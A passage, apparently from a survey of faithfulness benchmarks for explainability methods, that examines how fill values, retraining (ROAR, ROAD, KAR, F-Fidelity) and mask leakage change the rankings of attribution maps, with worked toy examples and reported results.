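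The proposition about noise has the order reversed. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so adding it to a feature with weight w raises the expected output by w/2. To keep the outputs low, the test should alter the features with the smallest weights first, but ranking by gradient puts the largest first. In the investment model, adding noise raises the expected prediction by $5 for x2 and about $0.53 for x1, so x1 should come first. The proposition would hold if the test subtracted the noise.

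The general point holds despite the error, because the best order depends only on the weights with added noise but also on the feature values with zero fill. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output would never change and all maps would tie. Picard and colleagues extend both propositions to insertion, so in theory insertion should depend on the fill value as much as deletion does.

### A reversal in the four-feature example

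Model B from the first section computes 6·x1 + 2·x3 + x4, and in its data x1 and x2 always equal the label. The true map is (6, 0, 2, 1), and the false map, (6, 5, 2, 1), gives credit to the unused feature x2. These are their AOPC scores over four removals with three different fills, where higher is better:

| Fill | True map | False map |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Mean of each feature (0.5) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
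| Average given the remaining features | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Filling pixels with the mean halves every drop in the score, so it doesn't change which map ranks first. The last fill, which Covert and colleagues recommend, reverses the result.

The true map removes x1 first and x2 last. While x2 remains, the fill uses it to restore x1 to 1, so the scores are 9, 9, 8.5, 8.1 and 4.5. The false map removes x1 and then x2. With both gone, x3 and x4 still make label 1 about 82% likely, so the fill for x1 is 0.82 and the score is 6 × 0.82 + 2 + 1 = 7.9. The false map's scores are 9, 9, 7.9, 5.7 and 4.5, which fall faster than the true map's. A more realistic fill can therefore make the test worse at detecting which features the model uses.

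### Eleven fills on two networks

To see how much the fill matters for real networks, Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the comparison with 11 fills:

- five plain colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median, and the photograph's own mean
- uniform or normal random noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole photograph or within a small area
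- pixels from a copy of the photograph with scrambled frequency components, either their strengths or their positions

Deletion ranked the methods very differently depending on the fill. Insertion rankings were much more stable across 14,000 explanations. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, deletion was again unstable and insertion somewhat so, across nine fills and 6,000 explanations. The paper plots the rankings without calculating how well they agree, so it is hard to say how large these differences are.

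Picard and colleagues do not take insertion's stability as a sign that it is reliable. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, which is out-of-distribution for the network. They argue that the test mainly rewards maps that make this image recognisable in the fewest steps, and that this depends less on the choice of fill.

To test this, they measured how unlike the training images each altered image was, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. For deletion, 80% came from a few early steps, when the images were still mostly in-distribution.

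These percentages measure where the score accumulates, which may not be where the methods differ. In a deletion test, the network's output is highest while the photograph is nearly intact, so the early steps contribute most of the area under the curve for almost any map. If the maps perform similarly in those steps, the less familiar images in later steps could still determine the ranking. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence against trusting insertion than for trusting deletion.

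### Removing information without confusing the network

A good fill should remove the information in the pixels it replaces without making the image unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that these aims conflict, because the fills that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. They measured how much information a fill removes by the network's average output on images that consist only of that fill, with a lower output meaning that more is removed.

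Some of the fills were not neutral either. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images made only of fill, it confidently assigned several of them to a class. Ancona and colleagues had noted that any fill is also a possible input, so a network cannot distinguish a missing pixel set to black from a pixel that really is black. They considered zero a reasonable default because a network's output for an all-zero input is often close to zero, but acknowledged that the choice is arbitrary.

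A generative model can fill gaps with realistic content, but it may put back what the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A correct map ranks the snow first, but the generative model replaces it with more snow, so the score hardly falls. If a map ranks the dog first, the generative model may replace the dog with snow, which gives the classifier even more evidence for "husky". Removed information was also put back in the four-feature example, when x2 was used to restore x1. In another of Picard and colleagues' examples, a random set of pixels and a structured one led to almost the same reconstructed picture, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

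They conclude that a fill should depend on the model but not on the individual photograph. To create one, they search for an image that makes the network's second-to-last layer output zeros. The last layer then receives no evidence for any class, and only its fixed bias terms affect the output. To keep the image natural-looking, they fix the strength of each frequency component at the dataset's average and change only how the components line up. The resulting images varied greatly across nine networks, which suggests that no single image is empty for all of them.

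This fill gave a better trade-off than the others Picard and colleagues tested, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. It also leaves the explained model unchanged. But the fill is optimised to give zero activations only when it covers the entire image. In a deletion test, pieces of it sit next to real parts of a photograph, and the edges between them could still affect the network. Picard and colleagues did not check whether this fill produces more faithful rankings.

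### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, accept that the images will be unfamiliar and change the score instead. Their starting point is the average class probability over a test that removes tiles in random order, which we can call R. If MoRF and LeRF stand for the average probability under each order of removal, a good map makes MoRF lower than R and LeRF higher than R. Adding the two improvements gives the symmetric relevance gain:

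(R − MoRF) + (LeRF − R) = LeRF − MoRF

The combined score is the area between the two curves, essentially the measure Schulz and colleagues used in their degradation test. Blücher and colleagues explain why it might reduce the influence of the fill. MoRF can be at most R below the random order, and LeRF can be at most 1 − R above it. A harsh fill that ruins the prediction almost immediately puts R near 0, which leaves MoRF little room to separate good maps from bad ones, while a gentle fill that hardly affects the prediction puts R near 1 and leaves LeRF little room. The two limits always add up to 1, so the maximum combined score is 1 for any fill.

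The data were consistent with this explanation. When R was higher, MoRF separated the attribution methods more (a correlation of 0.88) and LeRF separated them less (−0.92).

They tested the score in 40 set-ups with 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four numbers of tiles and two ResNet-50 networks. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, a colour from the photograph itself, tiles from another training photograph, an estimate from the surrounding pixels, and content generated by a diffusion model. Here are the rankings of three methods for two of the fills:

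| Fill | Order of removal | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Another training photograph | MoRF | Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, saliency |
| Another training photograph | LeRF | Relevance propagation, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | MoRF | Relevance propagation, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LeRF | Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, saliency |

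Changing the replacement value moved Integrated Gradients from first place to last under MoRF, and from last to first under LeRF. Across all 40 set-ups, MoRF produced 17 different rankings of the methods and LeRF produced 23. The symmetric score produced only 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For relevance propagation, the variance of the symmetric score was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 for MoRF and 0.013 for LeRF.

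The fill had the largest effect on R, but the number of tiles and the network also contributed to the disagreement. R typically varied by 0.188 across fills, 0.074 across numbers of tiles and 0.055 between networks. The two networks had the same architecture, but one had been trained with much more heavily altered images and still recognised objects when plain colours covered much of the photograph. How much a fill impairs recognition therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

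Picard and colleagues retested the symmetric score with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills and found that its rankings still depended on the fill. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not included fills that remove a lot of information. Testing more methods may also have contributed, since it creates more close pairs that can change places.

Combining the orders cannot solve the whole problem, as the investment model shows. The symmetric score removes a disadvantage that applies equally to both orders, but the choice between setting an input to zero and reducing it by one dollar changes the relative importance of the inputs themselves. The symmetric score still puts x1 first with zero fill, but it puts x2 first with a one-dollar reduction. In the four-feature example, the true map of model B scores 3.8 and the false map 2.6 with zero fill. When the fill depends on the remaining features,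 the true map scores 0.02 and the false map 0.44.

Attribution methods that use a fill themselves can also score higher when it matches the test's fill. In a comparison by Blücher and colleagues with 25 tiles, Shapley values had a symmetric score of 0.47 when they used the same fill as the test and 0.40 when they used the mean colour, the worst of the alternatives. Both scores were above relevance propagation's 0.35, so matching the fill explains only part of Shapley values' lead over it.

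The symmetric score requires no change to the model, so it is easy to add to an ordinary degradation test. But researchers can still choose a fill that favours their own method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this as an attack on the evaluation and shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings can greatly alter the results. The paper proposes ranking methods across many settings. This makes it harder to select a convenient result, but if the fills test different properties, an average over them may not measure any of those properties well.

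### Training one model on images with missing patches

Another approach is to make the network familiar with the fill. ROAR does this by training a new model for every attribution method. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, train only one for all of them. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches.
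2. Fine-tune the network on the training set, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the images.
3. Compute the attribution maps of the fine-tuned network and add up the attributions in each patch.
4. Remove each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the target class falls.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over the images.

The test never removes more than one patch, so the network was trained on the same kind of alteration. The choice of patches also doesn't depend on the attribution map or the class. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

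Familiarity with the fill changed the ranking of some of the best methods:

| Map | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform noise as reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero as reference | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE, zero fill | 0.192 | 0.131 |

Grad-CAM was well ahead on the original network but fell behind one version of Integrated Gradients after fine-tuning. The overall rankings remained similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Matching a method's reference value to the test's fill did not always help. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, RISE did better with zeros as its reference, but Integrated Gradients did better with random noise.

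The fill made little difference once the network had been trained on it. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested separate networks with random noise and with heavy blurring. The correlation with the method ranking for zeros was 0.99 for noise and 0.96 for blurring. This is the most encouraging evidence that rankings can be made independent of the fill, but it covers only three fills and the removal of one patch at a time, and the fills could differ more when larger areas are removed.

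Removing single patches also shares a weakness with Sensitivity-n at n = 1, because occlusion on the same patches would get a perfect score by construction.

Because the maps explain the fine-tuned network, the score measures how well a method explains that network and not the original. Hesse and colleagues therefore checked how much fine-tuning had changed it:

| Comparison | Average difference in the class probability | Average difference in the Grad-CAM map |
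|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16 before and after fine-tuning | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Original ResNet-50 and original VGG-16 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. The images that most strongly activated a sample of internal units also stayed much the same. These checks make a drastic change unlikely.

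However, similar outputs on complete photographs do not prove that the network relies on the same features. Models A and B give identical scores on all their data even though only A uses x2. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs without their most important patch from 41.94% to 53.97%, so it taught the network to make better use of what remained. The similar Grad-CAM maps are more relevant evidence, but Grad-CAM is one of the methods that the benchmark is supposed to evaluate.

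### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity also fine-tunes one network for all attribution methods. Zheng and colleagues remove a random sample of the highest-ranked features, rather than all of them at once, and record how far accuracy falls, averaged over many samples. They do the same with the lowest-ranked features, where a smaller fall is better.

The maps in this test explain the original network, but their scores come from a fine-tuned copy. If fine-tuning changes which features the copy uses, the test may give a lower score to a map that correctly explains the original. The test by Hesse and colleagues uses the same network to produce the maps and the scores.

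To check whether F-Fidelity ranks maps correctly, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an established method and replaced between 0% and 100% of each with noise, in steps of 20 percentage points. The less noise a map contains, the higher it should rank. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and this correct order when the tests removed top-ranked features from images. A score of 1 is perfect, and −1 means the test ranked the maps backwards.

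| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random samples, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, ordinary removal and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier maps higher. Only F-Fidelity got a positive correlation, and it was far from perfect. In the other three cases, removing random samples was enough without fine-tuning. When the tests removed the lowest-ranked features instead, all four, including ordinary removal, ranked the maps perfectly in every case.

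F-Fidelity's advantage also depended on the type of data. On sensor readings from boilers, its correlation was 0.86 when low-ranked features were removed, compared with 0.22 for ordinary removal. On short film reviews, ordinary removal already ranked the maps perfectly, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the language model's robustness to missing words.

Telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing two different methods, whose maps may be wrong in different ways. The experiment also assumes that the original map is good enough for noise to make it worse. Zheng and colleagues always replaced removed pixels with zeros and left alternatives such as blurring to future work, so their results do not show whether F-Fidelity would rank methods the same way with a different replacement.

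## Can the shape of the removed region change the score?

A retrained model can learn from the shape and position of the removed region as well as from the remaining pixels. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether a ball is on the left or the right of a photograph. A good attribution map highlights the ball, so ROAR replaces the ball with grey. The grey patch is always on the side given by the label, so a new model can predict the label from the patch with 100% accuracy. Since lower accuracy is better in ROAR, the good map gets the worst possible score.

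*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses a case like this to explain mask leakage. The mask is the pattern of removed and remaining pixels, and it leaks when its shape or position carries information about the class. Leakage has the opposite effect on scores in keep-and-retrain (KAR), where higher accuracy is better. In the paper's example, a map makes the test remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The retrained model reaches perfect accuracy, so the map gets the best possible KAR score even though it explains nothing.

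The fill value affects how much information about the label leaks. In the four-feature example, x3 matches the label 75% of the time and x4 matches it 60% of the time. Suppose a map ranks x4 last when the label is 1 and x3 last when the label is 0. After ROAR removes three features, the remaining one matches the label 67.5% of the time on average. But if the fill is 0.5, which never occurs in the data, which feature remains reveals the label, so a new model can always predict it correctly. If the fill is 0, a removed feature looks the same as a real 0, and the best possible accuracy drops to 80%.

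### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues analyse leakage with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. With two equally common classes, 1 bit identifies the class with certainty, and with 0 bits a model can do no better than chance. Mutual information limits a model's accuracy but does not determine it. With half a bit, for example, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

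If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained model can get from the filled image, which determines how accurate the model can be. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the image adds once the mask is known. The second is the class information in the mask itself. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask still adds once the filled image is known. If the fill is a uniform colour that reveals which pixels are missing, the mitigator is 0 and all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

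These are the values in bits for the ball example under ROAR:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Perfectly realistic background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The formula doesn't count information in the pixels that the mask also contains. In KAR, the ball stays visible and the mask outlines it, so either is enough to identify the side. But the feature information is 0, because the ball adds nothing once the mask is known. A large mask term therefore doesn't prove that the remaining pixels were uninformative.

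Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) avoid this in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They treat an explanation as a set of selected features, and call it "encoding" if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label beyond what their values already reveal. The map that uses the top and bottom of the image to signal the class is encoding, but a map that selects the ball is not, because the ball alone shows which side it is on.

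They also prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation its best score. In their example, a, b and c are random bits. The label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time if c is 0. The explanation selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never selects c, even though c determines which of the other two matters. A new model trained without the selected bit has 50% accuracy, the best possible ROAR score. Removing c instead gives 70%, a worse score, because a and b agree half of the time and then usually match the label.

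### How much real masks reveal

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case of leakage in L2X, a method that trains one network to select important pixels and another to predict the class from the selection. When L2X could select only one pixel of each handwritten digit, the second network still reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel cannot show what a digit looks like, so the first network must have learned to encode the digit in the pixel's position.

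L2X trains its two networks together, so they can develop such a code. Ordinary attribution methods have no training that would reward one, but their masks can also reveal the class. Rong and colleagues tested eight methods on CIFAR-10, using Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They trained a network on the masks alone, without the photographs' pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, while a network trained on complete photographs reached about 85%. A second network could distinguish uniformly filled pixels from original ones almost perfectly, so a retrained model could probably recover the mask.

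The experiment shows that a retrained model could perform well by using the mask. Rong and colleagues conclude from it that the remaining pixel values play little part in the evaluation, but that is too strong, because the pixels may have contained much of the same information as the mask.

Leakage can make ROAR and KAR disagree, because the accuracy it adds worsens a map's score in ROAR and improves it in KAR. Of the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked last in ROAR and first in KAR. Its retrained accuracy in ROAR was 74.9% after 10% removal and still 75.0% after 50%. Leakage may also have contributed to the nearly opposite ROAR and KAR rankings that Hooker and colleagues found on ImageNet.

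Leakage is not the only reason for strange rankings. Zheng and colleagues partly blame it for ROAR's failure on CIFAR-100, where ROAR ranked noisier Grad-CAM maps above cleaner ones. But ordinary removal made nearly the same mistake without retraining, so no new model could have learned to use the shape of the masks.

### How ROAD works

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", is Rong and colleagues' alternative to ROAR. It fills the holes so that they are hard to detect, and it doesn't retrain the model:

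1. Compute the map for each test image and select the highest-ranked share of pixels for MoRF, or the lowest-ranked share for LeRF.
2. For each selected pixel, write an equation that makes its value a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal neighbours 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
3. Insert the known values of the remaining pixels and solve all the equations together. Neighbouring missing pixels appear in each other's equations, so the test cannot fill them one at a time.
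4. Add a small amount of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
5. Run the original model on the filled images, record its accuracy and repeat for other shares.

For example, if a missing pixel's four direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and its four diagonal neighbours all have the value 0.3, its new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5, plus noise.

This "noisy linear imputation" works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The fill therefore blends in with its surroundings, and the noise stops a model from recognising missing pixels as exact averages. A network trained to detect filled pixels made far more errors with this fill than with a uniform colour. The fill cannot be fully independent of the mask if both contain information about the class, but the less the image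 reveals about the mask, the less class information can leak through it.

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) consider the method suitable only for images, because it depends on neighbouring features being similar. Their own test subtracts the attribution map from the image instead of deleting pixels. This can leak information in another way, because a retrained model could learn to recognise the subtracted pattern. They erase the traces with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise.

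### Consistency and cost

Rong and colleagues measured how well different versions of the test agreed on the ranking of the eight methods. These are the rank correlations on CIFAR-10 and on the larger photographs of Food-101:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, uniform fill | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, uniform fill | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
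| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| MoRF with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| LeRF with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the new fill made the two removal orders agree much better. On Food-101, it helped only with retraining. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking.

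Reduced leakage cannot explain all of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Agreement rose almost as much without retraining, when no model had learned to use the masks, so the more natural fill probably also helped by disturbing the original network less. Rong and colleagues tried filling the holes with a generative network, which hid the mask even better, but the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generated content sometimes added features, such as new patterns on a dog's body, which may have offset the benefit of hiding the mask.

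The evidence for skipping retraining is stronger. With noisy linear imputation, the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of at least 0.81 on both datasets. Evaluating Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. An ordinary degradation test with a uniform fill took 18 seconds, but its rankings had little in common with those from retraining.

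Agreement between MoRF and LeRF is also an imperfect measure of quality. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the two orders should disagree if a method is especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

### Choosing masks that cannot leak

Another way to prevent leakage is to train on masks that are independent of the class. Hesse and colleagues prove that this works for their test, which fine-tunes a network on images with one random patch missing. Knowing the class does not make any mask more or less likely, so I(M; C) = 0. The proof requires patches to be chosen without regard to the image's content, so segments that follow the outlines of objects could leak the class, even though they seem a more natural unit to remove.

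Removing whole patches makes the test less detailed, because it does not measure whether a map highlights the right pixels within a patch. Hesse and colleagues found similar rankings with 16 and 64 patches, so patch size may not matter much for comparing methods.

EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, trains a single model on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. The model learns to predict the label from any set of visible features, and an explanation scores well if the features it selects predict the label.

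Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X gives its highest possible score only to non-encoding explanations. But if explanations can select only one feature, the encoding explanation in the three-bit example gets one of the best scores. Their own score, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. The drawback of this strict rule is that, in the same example, an explanation that always selects c, which predicts nothing by itself, must rank above one that selects whichever of a and b matters.

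Leakage also depends on the task. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested attribution methods on small datasets whose labels follow logical rules. Integrated Gradients and several others rarely leaked on the simple datasets, but leakage was consistent on datasets built around "exclusive or", where the effect of one input depends on another. Recursive ROAR recomputes the maps after each removal. On text, its accuracy rises and falls as more words are removed, and Madsen and colleagues suspect that leakage is the cause.

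### Blurring a map improves its score

Hiding the mask does not remove all the effects of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo show this in the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring attribution maps before running the tests. Their argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that altering a map without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model. If such changes reliably improve a score, a better score does not prove that a map contains more information about the model.

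The earlier example of two random bits, in which the label equals the first and half of the models rely on each, shows how this can happen. If the bits are pixels, each original map gives 2 to the pixel its model relies on and 1 to the other, so it contains exactly 1 bit of information about the model. The processing step adds the map's two numbers, makes the sum the new first number, and subtracts a small amount, such as 0.5, to get the second. ROAR then removes the higher-ranked pixel:

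| Model relies on | Original map | Accuracy after removal | Processed map | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | (2, 1) | 50% | (3, 2.5) | 50% |
| Second pixel | (1, 2) | 100% | (3, 2.5) | 50% |
| Average | | 75% | | 50% |

The processed map is the same for both models, so it contains no information about which one produced it, yet it gets the better ROAR score. Swapping its two numbers would give an equally uninformative map with the worst possible score, 100%.

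For real images, Song and colleagues applied two simple operations to the attribution maps. A Gaussian blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest value in the surrounding 3×3 square. They tested nine maps, including controls, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 200 bird species (CUB-200). With three removal levels, this gave 81 comparisons for each operation.

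Under ROAR, blurring lowered average accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling lowered it in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Some differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same maps at several removal levels, but the pattern is still too regular to be chance.

Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results on every dataset and at every removal level. Its maps come from a coarse layer of the network and are already smooth, so further smoothing hardly changes which pixels the test removes. This fits the explanation that the other maps scored better because they became smoother.

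### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Two controls on CUB-200 show how much the shape of the removed region matters. Both remove the same number of pixels and ignore the model, but one removes random individual pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle. These are the retrained networks' accuracies:

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
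| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

After 90% of the pixels are removed at random, the rest still give a rough picture of the whole bird, while removing a block usually leaves only strips near the photo's edges. A random block therefore scores very well as an attribution map under ROAR.

This weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In the original ROAR study, both methods removed whole objects, while neither of the study's controls removed compact regions. Part of the methods' large lead over the random order may therefore come from the shape of the removed region, and removing a random block would have been a harder control to beat.

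Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each mask, which is low when neighbouring pixels tend to be removed or kept together. Before any blurring, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy between maps, depending on the dataset and removal level. The blurring experiments suggest that smoothness itself improves the score, because the method and the model stayed the same. Without them, the correlation could mean that better methods happen to produce smoother maps.

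ROAD may itself favour smooth maps, because its fill can restore an isolated missing pixel quite accurately from its neighbours but cannot reconstruct a bird's head from the surrounding sky. The similarity between neighbouring pixels that helps ROAD hide the mask would then also make scattered removal less damaging.

Mask leakage should have the opposite effect in MoRF tests with retraining. A smooth mask may show an object's outline more clearly, which would raise the retrained model's accuracy. Accuracy usually fell after blurring, so removing coherent regions seems to have had the larger effect.

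### Could the smoother map be more faithful?

The bias may be justified if networks recognise objects by coherent parts. Suppose a network identifies cars by their wheels, and its gradient map highlights scattered pixels within each wheel. Removing those pixels leaves the wheels recognisable. If the map is blurred, the test removes the entire wheels, which may better reflect what the network used.

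*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* supports this view. In its version of ROAR, only one of two related methods beat Grad-CAM, though both produced more detailed maps than Grad-CAM. The paper attributes the other's result to its grainy maps, which left parts of the important features available to the retrained model.

This reply is compatible with the data-processing inequality. Averaging ten readings from a noisy thermometer loses information about the individual readings, but the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. Similarly, a blurred map can contain less information about the model than the original map and still rank regions more accurately.

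However, the random blocks also lower accuracy, even though their placement doesn't depend on the model. A smooth map could therefore score well on ROAR because it finds the right region, because it removes a coherent region of any kind, or both. Comparing the map with an equally smooth random map would help separate these effects, since only finding the right region depends on where the map places its attributions.

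The distinction matters for current comparisons because some methods include smoothing and others don't. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD to compare its method with several others, including DAVE, which applies Gaussian and edge-preserving smoothing by default. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD to address mask leakage, and its method has the best combined MoRF and LeRF score on all three networks tested. These results don't show how much of any method's score comes from smoothness.

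Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they do not recommend abandoning either benchmark. They suggest reporting the total variation of the maps alongside the scores, so that readers can see whether smoother maps did better. They also warn that the structure of the data affects the results regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation. Their experiments cover only images, where neighbouring pixels contain similar information, and the bias may take a different form in text or graphs.

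## How often do the scores rank methods differently?

Changing the network or the dataset often changes which attribution method ranks best. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods with degradation tests on a range of image classifiers. The rankings were strongly correlated in only seven of the 36 comparisons where just the network or just the dataset differed.

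A ranking can also change because researchers use a different test, or the same test with different settings. Such a disagreement comes from the tests if the maps and the model stay the same, but when the model changes, it may reflect a real change in how well the methods work. For example, relevance propagation fails on networks with sigmoid units, so it should rank lower there.

Shanklin and colleagues use the term "rank non-equivalence" for cases where two measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such pair of explanations is enough to prove non-equivalence, so the proof doesn't show how common reversals are in practice.

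### The four-feature results together

In the four-feature example, we can trace every reversal to its cause. Model A computes 6·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3 + x4, and its occlusion map (0, 0, 2, 1) and Shapley map (3, 3, 2, 1) are both correct. Model B computes 6·x1 + 2·x3 + x4, so the map (6, 0, 2, 1) is correct and (6, 5, 2, 1) is incorrect. Removed features are set to zero except in one row, and the percentages are the best accuracy a retrained model can reach.

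| Test | A: occlusion | A: Shapley | Winner on A | B: true | B: false | Winner on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, 1 removal | 1.0 | 0 | Occlusion | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tie |
| AOPC, 4 removals | 3.4 | 4.6 | Shapley | 6.4 | 5.8 | True |
| AOPC, 4 removals, fill estimated from the remaining features | 1.4 | 1.8 | Shapley | 1.2 | 1.8 | False |
| Area between LeRF and MoRF | −1.0 | 1.4 | Shapley | 3.8 | 2.6 | True |
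| Sufficiency of the top feature (lower is better) | 7 | 3 | Shapley | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Sensitivity-1 | 1.00 | −0.64 | Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.51 | True |
| Sensitivity-2 | −0.36 | 0.56 | Shapley | 1.00 | 0.51 | True |
| Sensitivity-3 | −0.83 | 0.96 | Shapley | 1.00 | 0.51 | True |
| Infidelity, n = 2 (lower is better) | 6 | 6 | Tie | 0 | 12.5 | True |
| ROAR, 50% removed (lower is better) | 100% | 75% | Shapley | 100% | 75% | False |
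| KAR, top 25% kept | 75% | 100% | Shapley | 100% | 100% | Tie |

On model A, which method scores best depends on how many features are missing at once. Occlusion scores best on both tests that remove a single feature. The Shapley map scores best on every test that removes more, except infidelity at n = 2, where the maps tie.

On model B, the false map never outscores the true one when the test uses the original model and fills removed features with zero. Estimating the fill from the remaining features or retraining the model can reverse this result, because x2 can then substitute for the missing x1, and the false map scores better for crediting x2.

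A ranking can also depend on whether the test uses the size of the attributions or only their order. The map (9, 6, 8, 7) puts model B's features in the right order but gives them the wrong values. It scores better than the false map on AOPC but worse on infidelity for single features.

Studies of real networks often differ in several of these respects at once, so the causes are harder to separate.

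### Correlating methods or images

Researchers measure the agreement between two tests in two ways. They can average each method's scores over all images and correlate the averages across methods. A high correlation means that the tests rank the methods similarly. They can also take a single method and correlate its scores on the two tests across images, which shows whether the same images score highly on both.

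Two tests can rank methods the same way even when their scores for each method are negatively correlated across photographs. Suppose that on one test, method P scores 5 on one photograph and 3 on another, while method Q scores 4 and 2. On a second test, P scores 2 and 4, and Q scores 1 and 3. Both tests rank P above Q on both photographs, but the correlation between the two tests' scores across photographs is −1 for each method.

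A high correlation across images can also have little to do with the attribution maps. Some predictions change after almost any damage to the image, so their scores fall quickly in every removal test.

### Different tests on the same maps

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability checks from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and personality with tests. A reliable test gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be valid, though a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. They applied the checks to one network trained on CIFAR-10, using the dataset's 10,000 test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector.

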